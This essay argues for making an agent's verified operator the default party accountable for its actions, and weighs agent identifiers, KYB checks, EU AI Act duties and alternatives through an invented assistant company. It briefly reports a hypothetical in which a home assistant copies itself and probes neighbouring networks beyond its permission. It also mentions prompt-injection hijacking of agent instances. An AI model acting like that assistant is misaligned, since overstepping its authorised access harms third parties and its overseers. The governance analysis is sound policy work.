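# Verified operators as the default point of accountability for AI agents

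## The parties behind an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or online services, such as sending a message or placing an order, with little step-by-step direction from a person. If the message deceives someone or the order goes wrong, the software cannot pay damages or answer a complaint, so a person or organization has to. Several people or organizations are usually involved in a single action, and the recipient may be unable to identify any of them. One proposal is to identify the organization that runs the agent. By default, every agent acting on outside systems would carry that organization's name, which would first be verified through a know-your-business (KYB) check that establishes that the company exists, who owns it and who may act for it. The people who give the agent its tasks would stay unnamed unless someone had reason to identify them.

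The research behind the idea began with agent identifiers, unique strings that go with an agent's actions and may link to further information about it. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed them in *Visibility into AI Agents* as one way for regulators and the public to learn who uses agents, and where. The checks came from finance, where banks already have to establish who their customers are. Birch (2026) argues in *The Know-Your-Business Business* that agents need know-your-business (KYB) checks first, because an agent's credential means little if nobody has established that the company behind it is real. Since 2025 vendors have sold the combination of identifiers and checks as "know your agent". Shufti's product, for example, links each agent to a business that has passed KYB or an individual who has passed a know-your-customer (KYC) check, according to Help Net Security's *Shufti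 ties AI agent actions to verified owners and permissions* (2026).

This has become more urgent as agents have moved from answering questions to acting on other people's systems. In November 2026 United Airlines said it would block unauthorized third-party agents after seeing unintended purchases and account changes, according to Biometric Update's *Indicio*. A month later OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent complete purchases that the subscriber approves one at a time.

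### One enquiry, five parties

Harbour Desk Ltd, an invented company, leases a language model and runs an assistant that gathers information and sends enquiries for 40,000 subscribers. One subscriber, Ana, is moving house and asks the assistant to find a removal firm with a van available in the first week of March. The assistant reads several firms' websites and emails one firm to ask for a price.

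The company that supplies the model is the model provider. Harbour Desk is the operator because it wrote the assistant's standing instructions, chose its tools and offers it under its own name. A cloud host rents out the computers that run Harbour Desk's software. Ana, who set the task, is the end user. The removal firm is a counterparty, meaning any person, firm or service an agent deals with. The email service that carried the message is also a counterparty.

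These parties have access to very different amounts of information. Chan and colleagues point out in the visibility paper that whoever runs an agent for users can by default see everything that goes in and comes out, while the provider of an outside service sees only what reaches that service. So Harbour Desk can read Ana's request and every email the assistant sent for her, while the removal firm can read only the one email it received. The model provider processes the text that Harbour Desk sends it, but its customer is Harbour Desk, and it may know nothing about Ana beyond what that text contains. The cloud host may know little more than who pays for the machines. Much of the case for holding the operator accountable is that it is the only business in the chain that deals with both Ana and the outside world.

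Some companies fill several of these roles at once. OpenAI, for example, supplies both the model and the product in ChatGPT Agent, but this is not the usual arrangement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that only the frontier AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. Most of the products relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Like most businesses that offer an agent, Harbour Desk leases its model.

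The operator can also be hard to identify. HubSpot, a business software company, sells a tool called Breeze with which its customers configure agents, and Staufer and colleagues treat the result as a joint product that neither HubSpot nor the customer fully controls or can fully inspect. The term "deployer", common in the research, does not help much. The visibility paper uses it for the entity that operates an AI system and serves it to users, which covers both a company that serves a bare model and one that serves a finished agent. Harbour Desk and its model provider would both qualify. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that deployers can form chains and leaves the problem to later work. An operator, more narrowly, is the organization that configures an agent and runs it under its own name for its staff or customers. Harbour Desk is plainly the operator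 in the example, though people still dispute harder cases.

### What the counterparty could learn

Harbour Desk could let the removal firm assume that a person wrote the email, or it could disclose more, in increasing levels of detail.

| Level | What the removal firm would learn | Who else fits the description |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is involved | Software wrote the email | Anyone who uses any agent |
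| Model | The model's name and version | The users of every business that builds on that model |
| Operator | Harbour Desk Ltd | Harbour Desk's 40,000 subscribers |
| Agent instance | A reference for the running copy that wrote the email | Nobody else, but the reference need not reveal a name |
| End user | Ana's name | Nobody else |

Each level has a different use. If the firm knows that software wrote the email, it might reply in a more structured way, or not at all. It could use the model's name to look up published test results and known weaknesses, which matters more to a bank that lets agents into its systems than to a removal firm. The operator's name gives it a company to complain to, block or sue. The instance reference lets it tell this enquiry apart from the others that Harbour Desk's assistant sends. This helps because, as Chan and colleagues argue in the paper on IDs, copies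 of one system can behave differently, for example if one user gives harmful instructions or an attacker hijacks a single copy. They suggest that the last level, the user's identity, may suit only high-stakes settings, such as an AI system that a company connects to critical infrastructure.

The levels do not fit neatly inside one another. A model's name does not identify the operator, and a random instance reference is meaningless until someone with the records looks it up. One user can also have many instances. Chan and colleagues tie an instance to a user and a history of interaction, roughly a single chat session, and on their definition even regenerating a response starts a new instance, so Ana could easily have a dozen. An instance reference therefore identifies which run of the software did what more precisely than her name does, and it reveals much less about her.

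Companies' documented practice falls well short of the middle of the table. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented default for disclosing that an AI is at work. Seven had published stable technical identifiers that websites could use to recognize them. Six presented themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could check where they came from. The researchers read public material and corresponded with companies but did not test the agents, so some products may disclose more than their companies document.

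Signing has also developed since the end of 2025. By December 2026 SEON, which sells fraud-prevention tools, was checking agents' signatures to confirm which provider operates them, according to The Paypers' *SEON expands Know Your Agent tools for AI agents*. But signatures cover only agents that declare themselves. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, warns that other agents will work inside the customer's browser or app session, where the service may see only a logged-in customer. The service then lacks even the information in the first row of the table.

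### Disclosed and held identity

The proposal depends on the difference between disclosed identity, which the counterparty learns at once, and held identity, which the operator keeps on record and can look up later. The removal firm learns only the disclosed identity when the email arrives, but the operator's records could later reveal more.

Under the proposal, Harbour Desk would disclose its own verified name, perhaps with an instance reference, and would keep the record linking that reference to Ana's account. Suppose the removal firm receives sixty bogus bookings in a week, all from Harbour Desk's assistant. It sends the references to Harbour Desk, which finds that one subscriber is responsible and closes the account. The firm gets its remedy without learning the subscriber's name. If it wants to sue the subscriber, it needs the name, and whether it can get it depends on what Harbour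 Desk has on file and who can compel Harbour Desk to hand that over.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines identity binding as authenticating a legal identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. The paper stresses that this link "does not mean making the identity publicly visible". It compares the link with car licence plates, which tie a car to a driver through a registry, and with internet service providers, which can share information about a subscriber in response to a criminal investigation. It adds that a trusted intermediary, rather than the operator, could hold the information. The earlier paper on IDs similarly distinguishes parties who receive an identifier during the interaction from parties, such as auditors and regulators, who obtain it afterwards.

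*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses the credit card as an analogy. A shop checks that the card is valid, and the issuing bank keeps the cardholder's identity private unless legal process compels disclosure. (The paper's own scheme goes further than naming operators. It would have agents act through a new kind of registered company that humans own and AI systems run.) The analogy explains the idea well, but it may make an operator's identity records look more reliable than they are. US rules require a bank to form a reasonable belief that it knows each customer's true identity. The operator proposal places no similar duty on Harbour Desk to identify Ana. Harbour Desk might hold only an email address and a payment record, and a subscriber who planned to misuse the assistant could have supplied false details for both.

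A system can also reveal much less about who is behind an agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system in which a counterparty learns only that an agent belongs to some verified person or organization. An individual proves their identity once to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security, and the service passes a reference number to the State Information Center, a separate government body. The Center ties that number to the agent without learning the name. To trace an agent, a legal authority has to compel the Center to give up the number and then compel the Ministry's service to identify the person it refers to. The researchers, some of whom work for bodies that take part in the system, concede that this protection depends on institutions rather than mathematics, so a state that compels both bodies can identify anyone.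 They wrote before the planned launch in the third quarter of 2026 and report no results from use.

Their reason for concentrating on individuals is useful to the operator proposal. The Chinese system verifies organizations against a separate register, and He and colleagues treat individuals as the harder case for privacy because an organization's identity is already largely public record. Naming Ana therefore exposes a good deal more than naming Harbour Desk. The difference is smaller for small operators. He and colleagues point out that a small enterprise also has a real stake in not showing its legal identity to every platform its agent uses.

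### The two claims

The proposal claims that the operator's verified name is enough for most tracing and oversight, and that end users need not be exposed. Both claims need testing. If the first holds, Harbour Desk can serve as the accountability anchor, the party whose verified identity is attached to the agent's actions and who must answer for them first.

The tracing claim looks strongest for actions like Ana's enquiry, which any member of the public could have sent, and weakest where the counterparty already has a relationship with a particular person. Biometric Update reports a hypothetical case from a webinar by Indicio, a company that sells digital credentials. A traveller named Sarah gives her household assistant the login to her frequent-flyer account, and the assistant redeems 120,000 miles without her permission. Her husband may have asked about a flight, or an intruder may have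 taken over the account. The airline could not tell which of these happened just by knowing which company operates the assistant, and Indicio concludes that each agent should carry evidence of the person behind it. Indicio has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the problem is real. Loosemore's recommended checks take it into account. The service verifies the operator's signature, then checks whether the person's permission covers this exact action, then applies its own limits. Knowing the operator is enough only for the first check. Whether "most" is accurate therefore depends on whether agents mainly do things like Ana's enquiry or things like Sarah's redemption.

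The claim about end users covers only what the counterparty learns by default, so someone could still find Ana. A removal firm needs an address to quote properly, and the assistant may put it in the email even if the identifier omits it. Harbour Desk's records are also a risk, since Chan and colleagues note in the paper on IDs that a data breach or legal investigation can expose identifying information to people the operator never meant to have it.

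The two claims are also in tension. Harbour Desk's name is enough when one subscriber misbehaves only if Harbour Desk can work out which subscriber it was, so it has to keep records that connect each email to an account. The more complete those records are, the more information others could steal or demand. An operator that kept none would protect Ana best and could itself still answer for the assistant's conduct, but it could not trace a complaint about an abusive subscriber to that subscriber's account.

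## Who counts as the operator and why the proposal picks it

Harbour Desk can keep records and answer complaints only if everyone agrees that it is the operator. The more common term, "deployer", can refer to one company in research and another in law.

In their paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues define a deployer as an organization that runs AI systems for users. Their examples, as of April 2024, were Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional use. Chan and colleagues' definition therefore depends on who runs the system, while the Act's depends on who uses it.

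Suppose that Marlow Lettings, an invented letting agency, subscribes to Harbour Desk's assistant and has it email plumbers for quotes. Chan and colleagues would call Harbour Desk the deployer, because it runs the assistant for Marlow. Under the Act, the deployer is Marlow, because it uses the assistant in its business. Harbour Desk would instead be a "provider", the Act's word for whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

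Ana's enquiry is about moving house, which is personal, so the Act does not treat her as a deployer. Her assistant may have no deployer under the Act, unless a court decided that Harbour Desk is "using" its own product when it runs the assistant for her. By contrast, a company that runs an agent for itself on its own computers is a deployer under the Act, but Chan and colleagues treat systems that users run for themselves as a "decentralized" setting, which has no deployer.

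On the narrower definition of an operator given earlier, Harbour Desk is the operator for Ana and for Marlow alike.

The Act's definition still matters because it carries legal duties. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk AI systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, suspend it if it becomes dangerous, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) gives their start date as 2 August 2026, which was correct when it was written in April. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that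 EU safety law already covers.

Asking for removal quotes is not on the high-risk list, so Article 26 would mostly not apply to Harbour Desk and Marlow, even after 2027. Article 26 also doesn't require a deployer to put its name on the messages its agent sends. The Act separately requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but that is the least detailed level of disclosure.

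### Five hard cases

Harbour Desk is an easy case because one company configures the assistant, runs it and puts its name on it. In other arrangements, different firms do these things. The table shows the usual position in five of them, though a contract can change any entry.

| Case | Who controls the agent | Who holds its records | Who could stop it | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop uses a vendor's chatbot | The shop supplies the policies; the vendor controls the software | Mainly the vendor | Either one | The shop |
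| A reseller puts its brand on another firm's agent | Mainly the firm behind the brand | The firm behind the brand; the reseller has the customer accounts | Either one | Disputed |
| A business builds an agent on a platform | The business writes the instructions; the platform limits the tools | The platform | Either one | The business |
| An employee uses an agent without approval | The employee | The outside service, under the employee's account | The employee or the service; the employer only if it finds out | The outside service |
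| An agent hires a sub-agent from another firm | The hiring firm sets the task; the other firm configures the sub-agent | Each firm has its own part | Only the other firm can shut the sub-agent down | The other firm, for the sub-agent |

The shop's case has the clearest legal precedent, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which is not a court. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight after his grandmother died. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but Air Canada's employees later told him that the airline did not allow this.

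Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He called this "a remarkable submission" and considered the chatbot simply part of the airline's website (Low 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to a legal mailing list). According to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*, he found that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and was liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, roughly the difference between the two fares.

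If the test is whose website the chatbot is part of, a shop that rents its chatbot from a vendor is in the same position as Air Canada, because the customer came to the shop and got wrong information from it. But the decision has limited weight. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court. It also concerned a customer who knew which company he was dealing with, so it supports holding the operator responsible but doesn't show that an unknown operator needs to be identified.

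The vendor may also be liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim against a company that sells AI screening of job applicants to go forward in July 2024. The claim was that the company had acted as the employer's agent.

Resellers are harder because different parts of the definition of operator can fit different companies. Say a property website called Homeward offers Harbour Desk's assistant to its visitors as "Homeward Helper". The emails carry Homeward's name, but Harbour Desk wrote the instructions, runs the software and keeps the logs. A removal firm given only Homeward's name would complain to a company that may be unable to look up what happened, and if it had only Harbour Desk's name, it may not recognize the business it dealt with.

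Chan and colleagues offer a partial answer in an appendix. They suggest that a deployer building on another's system should pass along the other deployer's ID or include the same information in its own. Homeward would then put its own name first, since the removal firm has seen that name, and add a link to Harbour Desk. Adding the company that supplies the model would help less, because it could stop the assistant only by cutting off Harbour Desk and all 40,000 subscribers.

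On an agent-building platform such as HubSpot, the business that writes the agent's instructions and presents the agent as its own is the best candidate for operator. The platform must still be easy to reach because it holds the logs, but it may not know what its customers have built. Chan and colleagues describe a user who combines the outputs of two separate systems in a third system that the user runs. Neither deployer would detect the combined system, so neither could give it an ID.

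Blycha and colleagues believe that employees in most organizations now use agents without approval, and that directors are often unaware of it. They give no figures, and they are proposing a registration system that would address the problem, but the situation is easy to imagine. An accounts clerk might sign up to Harbour Desk with a personal card and have the assistant chase her employer's unpaid invoices. Under the definition, Harbour Desk is the operator. The employer did not configure the agent and cannot access its history, and the employer's name would not appear in the identifier.

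The employer could still be liable. Under US agency law, as Arbel and colleagues summarize it, an employee's act falls outside the job when it is part of an independent course of conduct not meant to serve the employer. Chasing invoices plainly serves the employer. Blycha and colleagues go further and argue, mainly from Australian and English law, that directors ought to know about harm from unapproved agents even if they don't. So a customer who receives a threatening invoice would find Harbour Desk's name on it but might have a better claim against the employer, which has never heard of Harbour Desk.

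Hired sub-agents spread control most widely. For example, Ana's assistant might pay an agent from another company, Tern Routing, to contact removal firms along her route. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organization may govern every agent and be able to intervene anywhere. Several organizations may agree on rules for a shared environment that none of them fully controls. On the open internet, there may be no governing authority. Harbour Desk moves from the first situation to one of the others when its assistant hires Tern's agent. It can then withdraw the job but cannot shut down the agent doing it.

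The removal firm would see Tern's name, which is correct but incomplete. Chan and colleagues would link the sub-agent's ID to the ID of the agent that created it, so that an investigator could trace it from Tern back to Harbour Desk. They give the example of a scammer whose agent sets up calling agents with several different deployers. The links depend on every company taking part, and Chan and colleagues concede that a scammer could choose deployers that issue no IDs. To address this, they propose that the telephone company refuse service to agents without IDs.

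Blycha and colleagues explain that the protocols agents use to connect to tools and to each other can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Kurtz and Krawiecka add that when agents hand work to one another, the companies involved rarely verify the relationship cryptographically or assign accountability explicitly. Responsibility is similarly split when an AI company has an outside partner run its tests.

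### The case for an organization

The argument for naming the operator is that an organization, unlike a software session and often unlike a private person, controls the agent's configuration, keeps records, continues to exist after the session ends, has assets and can be sued. A badly run company may not meet all of these conditions, but the proposal would apply to it too.

Control is the most important of them. Harbour Desk can change the assistant's instructions, remove a tool, require approval before a purchase, or stop an agent everywhere at once. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that malfunctions while gathering recommendations and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum can revoke the agent's access, but the agent can carry on at other sites. If the forums report the same ID to the deployer, the deployer can investigate and shut the agent down, though Chan and colleagues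 acknowledge that the deployer might not respond.

Arbel and colleagues give the main reason to doubt that controlling an agent's configuration means controlling the agent. An agent's goals come from its training, its standing instructions, the user's request and its stored memories, and no human fully controls or observes the mix. A company that checked every decision would also lose the benefit of using an agent. Arbel and colleagues conclude that holding people liable for harm they could not practicably have prevented deters nothing and may be unfair.

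Blycha and colleagues have a good reply, at least for negligence. Companies have published enough incidents of agents exceeding their instructions that a deployer should expect this kind of harm, even if it could not have predicted the particular email or purchase. Legal foreseeability generally depends on the kind of harm. An operator can also take simple precautions, such as setting a spending cap. Whether deployers should pay even when they took every reasonable precaution (strict liability) is a separate question, which Blycha and colleagues describe as unresolved.

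The proposal can't assume that operators will keep full records. Harbour Desk is in the best position to keep a full history, but the Act's deployer duties require it to do so only for high-risk uses. Arbel and colleagues observe that anyone who might be liable for an agent's actions would, all else being equal, prefer those actions to be hard to trace. An operator that deletes its logs every week saves on storage and makes itself harder to sue. The proposal therefore needs a rule on what operators must keep. Chan and colleagues point to finance, where institutions have to keep records for fixed periods.

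The story that opens Arbel and colleagues' paper gives the clearest example of why the accountable party should last longer than a session. A home assistant called Claude starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a household's internet connection, and other companies' agents join in. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the network has been using a defense contractor's access points. The small agents that probed the nearby networks no longer exist, and nobody will claim the agent that authorized the connection. A registered company would probably still exist. But companies can also close, and a person who plans to misuse an agent can set up a company for the purpose, so shell companies are a problem for any scheme that relies on company names.

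A company may have few assets as well as a short history. An airline can easily pay one customer 650.88 dollars. If a faulty update to Harbour Desk's assistant caused the same loss to one subscriber in a hundred, the total would be about 260,000 dollars, and a small company that rents its model and its computers might have far less than that. Limited liability would then usually protect its owners. Arbel and colleagues note that courts can "pierce the veil" and make owners pay when a company has too little capital or exists to hide a fraud, but this takes a lawsuit. The removal firm may therefore know which operator to sue without knowing whether suing is worthwhile. Insurance is more practical than pursuing the owners. Blycha and colleagues warn that if the law imposed strict liability before companies had good ways to manage and insure the risk, the scale of that risk would discourage the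 use of agents.

Being able to sue the operator is of limited use when the operator is abroad or can shift the blame. In Arbel and colleagues' story, every AI system claims that it followed the user's instructions, and the network-mapping service claims that it only relayed data that users provided. Real companies could do the same. Harbour Desk could blame the model, the model provider could blame Harbour Desk's instructions, and both could blame Ana.

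The best answer is that the accountability anchor only has to respond to a complaint first. The removal firm takes its complaint to Harbour Desk, which then recovers what it can from its suppliers or subscribers. Moffatt's claim against Air Canada worked the same way, and he did not have to establish whether a supplier owed the airline money. The proposal is therefore more modest than it first appears, since it settles where a complaint starts but not who finally pays.

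The proposal picks the operator over the model provider because the operator has more control over the agent. It decides what the agent is for, what it can access and who can use it. The operator's other advantages explain why the proposal picks an organization rather than a person or a session, but they don't favour the operator over the provider, which often has more money, will probably last longer and is at least as easy to sue. Arbel and colleagues make a similar point about control in their story. They say it would be naive to assume that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had told its models to break into a network, when a user's mistake or misconduct is more likely. If operators turn out to have little real control, most of the case for choosing them over model providers disappears.

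Making the operator the default point of accountability would not excuse model providers, which sometimes run agents themselves. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case follows incidents involving OpenAI's own agents.

### Other candidates

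Some would rather each agent had a named human owner, an employee who answers for it inside the company. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will go some way toward this by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that most organizations in 2026 cannot say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm. This is their general judgment, not a survey result, but if it is even partly right, the removal firm could contact the verified company and reach nobody who knows what the assistant does. A named owner would have a reason to review the agent's permissions and would know how to turn it off.

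An employee's name, however, works badly as the identity shown to outsiders. Employees change jobs and rarely have the money to compensate anyone. A company might also choose a junior employee to take the blame for a system that senior managers approved. Showing the name to every counterparty would expose a private person, which the proposal tries to avoid for end users. It makes more sense for Harbour Desk to record an owner for each agent and give the name to an investigator with good reason to ask. Used that way, the named owner makes up for a weakness in the operator proposal.

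Others would hold the customer accountable, following ordinary agency law, under which someone who authorizes another person to negotiate is bound by the resulting deal. This approach suits contracts well. If Ana's assistant books a van, the removal firm treats Ana as its customer and expects her to pay. Harbour Desk's name would do little to help the firm collect the bill. "Thin" identity, a term from Arbel and colleagues, means connecting an AI system's action to a human principal. That principal could easily be the customer, since Arbel and colleagues want the law to find the people most able to control the agent.

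The idea works best when the customer is a business. Marlow Lettings loses little privacy if the email to the plumber names it, the plumber needs to know whose boiler it is, and the Act already treats Marlow as the deployer. The identifier should probably give both names, Marlow's for the job and Harbour Desk's for the software. The idea works worst for someone like Ana, who cannot see the assistant's instructions and may have few assets. If a bug makes the assistant send the same enquiry five hundred times, she can do little except close her account. The customer should answer for what it asked the agent to do, and the operator for how the agent behaved. Private individuals who run their own agents are both customer and operator, and need separate treatment.

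The most ambitious candidate is the AI-run company that Arbel and colleagues propose, which they call an algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp". It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. When the owner sets one up, an AI manager would receive a secret cryptographic key, and any action signed with that key would legally count as the A-corp's own. The manager could give other AI systems limited permissions, for example to inspect a network without changing it or to spend up to 100 dollars. A public registry would hold the matching public keys, so a bank could check both the identity and the limits in a fraction of a second. The registry would also link each A-corp to its human owners.

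This would solve two of the problems in the hard cases. A sub-agent that acts with an A-corp's permission acts for that A-corp, however briefly the sub-agent exists. The A-corp also could not escape responsibility by arguing that the sub-agent had exceeded its authority, as ordinary companies sometimes do about employees, because the law would not recognize the sub-agent as a separate actor.

Arbel and colleagues want the law not only to make AI systems traceable but also to influence them directly, because owners cannot watch every decision. The law would do this by taking away money and computing power that the systems need for their goals. An AI manager that shared its key carelessly could lose everything the A-corp owned. Over time, they argue, the surviving A-corps would be those whose AI systems worked towards consistent goals. This economic argument assumes that agents will respond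 to a threatened loss of resources roughly as firms do, which is untested because no A-corps exist. The operator proposal doesn't need this assumption because it relies on human managers who already worry about fines and lawsuits.

A-corps would also be more burdensome than naming the operator, which uses companies that already exist. Arbel and colleagues doubt that companies would adopt A-corps widely by choice, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car does not choose whom to deal with, and some buyers and sellers would prefer not to know. They would eventually have the law require registration for agents that take public-facing actions and require businesses to check the agents' credentials. They would also give owners limited liability by default, partly to encourage adoption. This brings back the problem of companies without assets, though they would consider unlimited liability if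 experience showed a need for it. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, whom they cite as an opponent, wants to ban companies run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime.

Ana's privacy would depend on who owned the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues would require its owners to disclose who they are when they set it up, and would require changes of ownership to be recorded publicly. In their credit-card analogy, though, the counterparty learns no names in an ordinary transaction. Both can be true if Harbour Desk owns the A-corp, in which case the removal firm would learn about as much as it would under the operator proposal. But if Ana owned the A-corp behind her own assistant, anyone able to search the ownership records could find her name.

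## Which oversight goals need only the operator's name

Making Harbour Desk the first company to answer for its assistant doesn't settle how much people can do with its name. A removal firm can complain with little more than the name, but a police officer tracing a phone scam needs much more information, which Harbour Desk may not have. The main research on what identifiers can do is three papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI: *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). All three come close to proposing verified operators as the default point of accountability, but none does.

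### What the three papers propose

In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues consider three measures for showing regulators and the public how people use AI agents: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen so that whoever runs it can step in, while logs keep a record for later investigation. Monitoring can work without logs, much as a chat service can filter messages without storing them, so an operator could be good at stopping bad behaviour and still be unable to explain it a month later. When the paper appeared, some cloud providers already offered business customers terms under which they kept no logs or, in Google's case, kept them for only 72 hours.

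The designer of an identifier must decide which of an agent's outputs carry it, who can see it and how specific it is. A purchase might need an identifier even if a minor request doesn't. A bank might see an identifier that is hidden from the other party to the payment. The identifier might show only that an agent was involved, or it might also show which one.

It can also lead to a longer record, which Chan and colleagues call an agent card. The card could describe the underlying system, including its test results and past incidents, and the particular copy, including its tools, its permissions and the goal its user gave it. It could also list the people and companies involved, from the user and the developers to anyone the agent has dealt with. A complete card for Ana's assistant would name Ana, state that she is moving house and list the firms it had contacted. Chan and colleagues don't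 want that much information for every agent. They think the amount should rise with the risk of the activity.

In their paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues define an ID as a container for an identifier, which picks out one instance, and attributes, which are any information about that instance. An attribute can concern the instance's behaviour, properties, context (such as its standing instructions) or relationships to other instances. It can also be more or less specific. A record of past incidents might cover one instance, one user, everyone who used the version of GPT-4 dated 9 April 2024, or every version of GPT-4. They compare an ID to the tail number on an aircraft, which identifies one plane and lets an inspector look up both that plane's history and facts about its model.

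Their basic ID format is a system identifier followed by an instance identifier. They tentatively suggest attaching a system card (the developer's published description of the system), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. That list doesn't include the operator's name, but elsewhere they mention the deployer's name as something an ID could include, and their scenarios assume that whoever receives an ID can find the deployer.

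They would tentatively reserve user identity for high-stakes settings. They add that even if an ID included the result of a know-your-customer check, perhaps only government authorities should be able to read it, and anyone who obtained it could still pass it on. The limit to high-stakes settings is a judgment about proportion, not a finding. In the infrastructure paper, Chan and colleagues list as an open research question when an ID should link to information identifying the user.

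The infrastructure paper covers a wider set of systems outside the agent that shape its dealings with others, including ways to undo its actions. Three of them concern attribution: identity binding, certification (making, checking and revoking claims about an agent), and agent IDs, which can show the results of both. Identity binding attaches a legal identity to an agent. That identity can be a corporation's, so a message carrying Harbour Desk's verified name would be a simple case.

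### What they support and what more they ask for

The clearest support for an operator default is an example in the visibility paper, in which several people report that an agent is running a financial scam. A regulator matches the identifier on the agent's transactions to its agent card, then asks the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. The regulator does not need the user's name to do this. Chan and colleagues also suggest that financial institutions could refuse agents that lack identifiers from certain trusted deployers. A bank that did so would decide which agents to trust based on the company deploying them, as in the operator proposal.

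The papers' requirements go beyond the proposal in two ways, and the far more important one is an identifier for each instance. Chan and colleagues argue that existing tools do not provide this. An agent's access token at one service does not identify it at another, and a user account lumps together everything that one person's agents do. An operator's name is coarser still, because it covers both Ana's single enquiry and the spam sent by a hijacked copy of the assistant.

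In the infrastructure paper, Chan and colleagues sketch a company staffed mostly by AI agents. They also suggest that each agent should have at least one human who can answer for it, and that counterparties or a third-party mediator should be able to find out who that is. Harbour Desk's registered name would not meet this standard unless the company also recorded a named owner for the assistant.

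The papers propose narrower coverage, though. The operator proposal would apply by default to every agent that acts on outside systems. The paper on IDs recommends limited experiments and would aim any requirement at settings where an AI system can do a lot, such as making large payments or contacting people. Even there, Chan and colleagues would have services slow down agents without IDs rather than refuse them. The operator proposal therefore requires less information than the papers propose, but from many more agents. The papers give good support for making operators easy to reach but only weak support for requiring this of everyone.

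None of the three papers tests an identifier in use; they argue from scenarios they present as hypothetical. In an *International AI Safety Report* update on technical safeguards, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) concluded that identity schemes for agents were at an early stage and that it was too soon to say whether they would be effective or practical at scale. How much an operator's name can do therefore has to be judged case by case.

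### Six goals, one at a time

The table shows what each goal requires if verification works, meaning that the name on the message really is Harbour Desk's and nobody has forged an instance number.

| Goal | What the counterparty must learn | What the operator must hold | Is the operator's name enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding whom to contact | The operator's name and a working address for complaints | Nothing about the user | Yes |
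| Stopping a malfunctioning agent | The operator's name, plus an instance number if the counterparty wants to block that agent itself | A way to find and stop the running copy | Usually, if the operator responds quickly |
| Checking a certification | The operator's name for claims about the company or product; an instance number for claims about one run | The evidence behind the claim | For some claims |
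| Investigating scam calls by sub-agents | The operator and instance number behind each call | Links from each agent to the one that created it, and the user's account | Only as a starting point |
| Measuring agent use | That an agent is involved, and who operates it | Totals by type of use | For traffic, but not for numbers of agents or users |
| Limiting one actor with many accounts | The operator's name, and some assurance that different accounts belong to different people | Enough about each user to spot duplicates | No |

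The proposal works best for finding whom to contact. Harbour Desk can receive a complaint about its assistant without knowing anything about Ana, and an instance number would add only convenience. But a name would not be enough without a monitored address, and a KYB check does not establish that anyone at the company reads the complaints.

Stopping an agent is a little harder, because the operator has to find the right copy. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could instead notify the user, who could shut down her own agent. They keep the deployer as a backup because users may be careless or have many agents running in the background. For a subscriber like Ana, the deployer would probably have to stop the agent in most cases.

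An operator's verified name is enough to match a certificate about a company's practices to the right business, but not to match a certificate about a single run to the right agent. Harbour Desk, for example, might have an auditor's certificate that it deletes sensitive information after use, or that staff regularly review what the assistant does. The removal firm needs only the verified name to check that this certificate belongs to Harbour Desk. In one scenario from the paper on IDs, a user is about to share sensitive information with somebody else's agent and wants to know that nobody has hijacked it by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. A trusted third party examines the agent's history, finds no such instructions and adds a certificate to its ID. The user needs to know that this certificate belongs to the agent she is dealing with, and the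 operator's name isn't enough to establish that, because the same company may run one instance that has been hijacked and another that hasn't.

An operator with excellent security could still have a compromised instance, and hijacking is common enough to make this a concern. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025 showed that attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time. One drawback of certifying each run is that the certifier would read everything the user had asked the agent to do. Chan and colleagues suggest testing the agent's behaviour while it runs instead.

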